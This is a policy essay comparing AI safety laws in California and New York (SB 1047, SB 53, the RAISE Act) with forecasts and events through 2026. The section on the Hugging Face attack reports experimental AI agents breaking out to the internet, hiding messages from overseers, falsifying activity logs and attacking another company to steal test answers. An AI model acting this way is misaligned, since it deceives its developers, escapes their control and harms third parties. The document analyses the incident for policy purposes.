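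A governor of New York can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. In December, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul wanted to replace the bill's whole text with SB 53's, almost word for word. Two people who had seen the proposal described it to her. One said that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling, and that signing this version would differ little from a veto. The sources also said Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked.

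Supporters objected most to three losses:

- **The release ban.** Under Hochul's text, a company had to publish its safety framework and summaries of its test results, but it could still release a model that failed the tests.
- **The spending test.** SB 53's main duties depend on revenue, so they would miss a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be training large models without selling anything.
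- **The distillation clause.** Legislators had meant it to cover the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the output of larger ones. "They just let China off the hook," one source said.

The first objection was correct. The second was mostly correct, although a developer with no revenue would still have had to report incidents and publish a short report on each model. The third overstated the clause's effect, because DeepSeek would have been covered only if it had spent over $100 million on frontier models.

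Lapowsky also wrote that Hochul's text required companies to report incidents only after harm had occurred. This was true of most incidents, but SB 53 makes an exception for models that deceive their developers. California's text was also stricter than New York's in a few respects, including its lower casualty threshold and its coverage of models that escape human control without committing a crime.

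One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that a super PAC's campaign against Bores had "scared" the governor. Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations had no effect on decisions, and Bores had recently held a fund-raiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul. She briefly explained the change when she signed the bill, although Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that she gave no public explanation. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, which said that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point about the safety protocol, which the June text defined in five general paragraphs, whereas California's law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. But a lack of detail doesn't explain why she dropped the release ban instead of clarifying it.

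### What legislators won back

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, after she and legislative leaders had agreed on its replacement. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days. Companies would also have to explain "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to explain only how they "approach" them. The maximum fine for repeat violations rose to $3 million. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling".

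The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) supports Gounardes on several points but not on whistleblowers. Unlike California's law, New York's adds no protections for them. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that legislators left them out because New York's general whistleblower laws may already apply.

The faster deadline was also a smaller win than it looked, because the final law had a much shorter list of reportable incidents. The June text would probably have required a company to tell the state within three days if its most powerful model was stolen. The final law, like SB 53, requires the company to report the theft only if somebody is killed or injured.

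The most important addition was the new state office. It can write regulations and require companies to report or publish more, a power California gave no agency. Large developers must fund the office, file a disclosure statement with it and renew the statement every two years. Privately held companies must name anyone who owns 5 per cent or more. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This is registration rather than licensing, because the text gives the office no explicit power to reject a proper filing. The June text did not require registration. EconoTimes reported that the office opened registration in November 2026.

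The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), said the law "expands access" to incident reports, but that access is for other government bodies. As in California, the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary.

Phillips-Robins and Singer thought the similarity between the two states' laws mattered more than the differences. People had warned that each state would write its own rules for frontier models, but New York had copied California. American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for the amendments, but its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* still complained of a "growing patchwork" for small developers. The final text gives that complaint little support, because its few duties for smaller developers closely resemble the ones they already have in California.

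### What remained of the guide, and of its forecast

The chapter amendment took longer than the negotiations had. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after becoming law. On a literal count, the original RAISE Act, including its release ban, was therefore in force for eight days before the amendment repealed it and moved the starting date to 2027.

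By then, most of the guide's account of the bill was out of date:

| What Mowshowitz described in June 2025 | The final law |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers that have spent $100m on training | Basic duties above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500m in revenue |
| Distilled models covered above $5m | No separate rule for distillation |
| Critical harm to 100 people | Catastrophic risk to more than 50 people |
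| Protocol published before release | Framework published, with no link to a release date; report on each model due by its release |
| No release of models with unreasonable risk | No ban |
| Attorney general can seek court orders and fines of $10m and $30m | Fines of $1m and $3m; no mention of court orders |
| Incidents reported within 72 hours in a short, plain statement | Kept, for fewer kinds of incident |
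| No private lawsuits under the act | Kept |

*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was one of the few reports to mention the change in when safety plans had to be published. The June text had also let the attorney general ask a judge to stop a violation, which could have included a dangerous release, but the final text lists only fines. That change drew less attention, and neither Lapowsky nor *City & State* mentioned it.

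Mowshowitz had also published a forecast of what Hochul would do, again generated by o3-pro. It gave a 65 per cent chance that the bill would become law as passed and a 15 per cent chance that it would become law with chapter amendments. The combined 80 per cent was well above the 57 per cent that a prediction market gave for any version becoming law. Hochul did sign, but with amendments, the outcome the forecast had put at only 15 per cent. Giving equal chances to a veto, a clean signature and an amended bill would have been more accurate. The guide quoted these odds without discussing how much an amendment might change, and the amendments changed nearly everything the guide had explained.

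## 2026: the guides' predictions against events

Newsom's veto left most forecasts about SB 1047 untested, but events in 2026 allow a partial check. SB 53 took effect on 1 January. In July, OpenAI's experimental models broke into another company's servers. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it trains many of its models with less computation than outsiders had assumed.

### Leading models below 10^26 operations

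Supporters admitted that the bills' shared threshold of 10^26 operations was crude but defended computation as the best available proxy for danger. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), has since weakened that defence by writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

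It matters legally whether this figure includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's first training run. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had clarified that it does. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more. Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for the company's Opus 4 models and now thinks several of them fell below the threshold.

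Suppose a company trains one of the best models of 2026 with 6 × 10^25 operations. At Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the computing would cost about $42 million. The model would have fared differently under successive versions of the bills:

| Text | Would it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Probably, through the performance test |
| SB 1047, final text | No; too few operations and too low a cost |
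| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No, unless the company had distilled it from a frontier model and had spent over $100m on such models |
| SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act | No; too few operations |

The February test would probably have covered a leading model of 2026, which would easily match the performance of one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This is not certain because the bill never specified the benchmarks and referred to "similar" performance, though a court would have been very unlikely to exempt a model for being better.

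The final text of SB 1047 would also have been hard to fix. From 2027, a state agency could have lowered the computation threshold to, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, but the model would still have been exempt because it cost less than $100 million. Only the legislature could have changed that dollar threshold, which Mowshowitz's 2024 guide had offered as a reassurance.

SB 53 has no minimum training cost. Its definition of a frontier model counts the developer's later training toward the compute threshold, so a company can't stay under the threshold by doing half the training after the first run. This doesn't change whether the law covers the Claude models Kaplan described, because Anthropic's figure already includes later training. New York's rewritten act uses the same threshold.

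Anthropic as a company is probably still covered, if Nesov is right about its largest models. But the duty to publish a report on each new model applies only to frontier models as the law defines them. A company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would escape SB 53 entirely, however high its revenue. The California Legislature had foreseen a related problem, and its finding about smaller companies in *California SB 53* (2025) also mentions models "behind the frontier". The models Kaplan described, though, came from one of the largest AI companies, and some were at the frontier.

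### Who foresaw the problem

Critics, starting with Ball in February 2024, were right that efficiency would matter. A performance test could soon have covered small companies. Nesov estimates that the training improvements available in 2026 let a developer get the same result with about a third of the computation. If efficiency improved that much every year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026. At Clark's price, that is roughly $8 million, which plenty of start-ups could raise.

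The critics attacked the only clause in the bill that accounted for more efficient training. After legislators deleted it in June 2024, better training methods moved models outside the bill's scope, the opposite of what Midha had warned founders about. The Claude figures show this effect at a very large company.

Mowshowitz, who defended the performance test and objected to its removal, has a better record on this clause. However, his warning about the $100 million minimum that replaced it concerned cheaper computing. He said less about models needing fewer operations, which also undermines the 10^26 test.

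The complaint about smaller models in Newsom's veto message has also held up, though Alexander may have been right to doubt the motive behind it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same threshold for computing operations as SB 1047.

Restoring the performance test would have been only a partial answer, because by 2026 it would have covered many models well behind the frontier, including some from small companies. Whether that is a fault depends on the law's purpose. A fixed standard makes sense if the concern is that a model can help someone build a weapon, since that model remains just as dangerous after better ones appear. But if the aim is to supervise a few companies doing something new, the standard has to rise with the frontier.

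AI companies are now discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they agree on limits based partly on it. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about benchmarks in his first post on SB 1047.

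### The Hugging Face attack and SB 53

In an internal test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents found a software flaw that gave them unauthorised access to the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports, drawing partly on an investigation by METR, that agents left secret messages for one another on a message board and falsified parts of their activity logs. It says about 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

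At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

After the late cuts that the California Assembly's committee listed in 2025, most of the law's categories require somebody to be hurt, and nobody was. The clause on deceptive models is harder to rule out because it doesn't require an injury. Agents that fake their logs are deceiving their developer. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this was a test of hacking ability, so that exclusion probably doesn't apply. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion is defensible if he thought the attack did not show such a risk, but one could also argue that it did, because hundreds of agents broke out and attacked a company together.

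Ball had worried that the deception clause would flood the state with reports, but the final, narrower version produced none in this case. *Transformer*'s doubts about enforcement without audits look better founded, although it expected insiders to reveal violations, and here the first warning came from the victim, Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

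OpenAI then gave outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research access on terms it set. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Calvin praised the report but said it did not discuss "OpenAI's organizational failures". The audit that legislators cut from SB 53 would not have filled this gap in 2026, because it would not have started until 2030.

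How well companies are following the rest of the law is also uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark is evidence that the state knew little about compliance, but it doesn't show that companies had broken the law.

### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). He sued the company in November, accusing it of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

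The state had laws older than SB 53 to use. The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and doesn't mention SB 53. Unfair-competition suits can rely on breaches of other laws, though, so the caption alone doesn't rule out a claim based on SB 53.

The suit partly supports both sides of the 2024 argument over whether existing law was enough. An attorney general could sue a developer over its internal testing without SB 1047. By the same reasoning, California developers already faced this kind of liability, so the bill would have added less than its opponents feared. Both points depend on the state winning, and the suit came about four months after the attack.

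### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed it would. He is probably right about reporting. The California Legislature's final text counted autonomous behavior that no user had requested from a covered model, or a failure of critical controls, as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers had not increased the risk of a mass-casualty attack. The experimental models would also have had to pass the bill's computation and cost thresholds, and Kaplan's figures show that a leading model might not.

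Reporting an attack is different from preventing one. For models that OpenAI was still testing, the relevant duties in SB 1047 were those that began before training, such as security and the shutdown rule. The bill's best-known rule, the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, would not have applied. Calvin also mentions mandatory audits, which would have begun in 2026, but an auditor hired that year might not have reported by July.

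The attack also strengthens the case for a rule that legislators deleted in June 2024, which banned developers from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. OpenAI's models did harm before their release, although a developer would still have had to foresee the danger before training began.

### Costs, departures and withheld models

Critics had also predicted heavy compliance costs, companies leaving California and models withheld from its residents. Too little evidence exists to settle any of these predictions, and SB 53 would be a poor test of them anyway because it left out the release ban and new liability that opponents had feared most. Companies that stay in California under SB 53 might still have left under SB 1047.

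OpenAI's behaviour is the best indirect evidence on whether such laws drive companies away. It had opposed both bills, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company planning to leave because of a law would be unlikely to ask the state to strengthen it. But OpenAI can afford compliance staff that a smaller competitor can't, so its request is weak evidence about start-ups.

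The forecast of a patchwork of conflicting state laws had not come true by October 2026. AEI found that California, New York and Illinois had all built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### A light law that may become heavier

OpenAI and Ball had both warned in 2025 that later legislators might make SB 53's light rules heavier. This forecast is doing well. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) appeared on 18 November, less than fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. It recommended that:

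- the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies
- independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of incident
- the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

Several of these go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which let developers write their own safety protocols and left any order to shut down a model to the courts. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) called the proposal a "kill switch", the phrase opponents had used against Wiener's bill.

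The recommendations are not law, and they don't show that SB 53 caused its own expansion. Newsom's announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments, whereas critics had feared that officials would add rules whether or not anything went wrong.

### What the two sides say now

In his interview with Mission Local, Wiener said that events had proved the bill's supporters right and its critics wrong. He has a point about the critics who had called such risks science fiction, though one of them, Ball, had changed his view about a year before the cyberattack. But the attack doesn't refute the many objections about vague wording, open models or the case for federal law.

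Bores and Calvin also called the veto a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Most of the eight House Democrats who had asked Newsom for a veto declined to comment or didn't respond. Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI.

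Ball expected Congress to act once models did something frightening. The Hugging Face attack was frightening enough for more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies to call for slower development, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. Less than five months is a short time for Congress, so Ball's forecast hasn't failed, but waiting for a federal law has already done more harm than its advocates expected.

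Supporters have changed their views of state law as well. In February 2026, Wiener responded to President Trump's order discouraging state regulation by saying that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By September he was calling for leading companies to slow AI development, but not to pause it completely.

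Zvi Mowshowitz has changed his position on state legislation the most. In his first post on SB 1047, he generally opposed California acting as though it were the federal government. On 8 December 2026, in *RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27*, he wrote that calling for a federal bill instead "is no longer credible". He strongly endorsed AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan had introduced the day before, saying it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", provided that legislators fixed its technical problems.

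Mowshowitz also endorsed SB 27, a much more aggressive bill from State Senator Josh Becker. It would limit the share of computing that companies use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, delay the use of new models in AI research and let the government limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is urgent enough to take that risk.

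SB 53 was less strict than SB 1047, the bill Mowshowitz defended in 2024, and he now thinks SB 53 is too weak. If legislators pass anything like SB 27, opponents of SB 1047 will have traded a bill that mostly let companies write their own safety plans for one that limits how companies do research.
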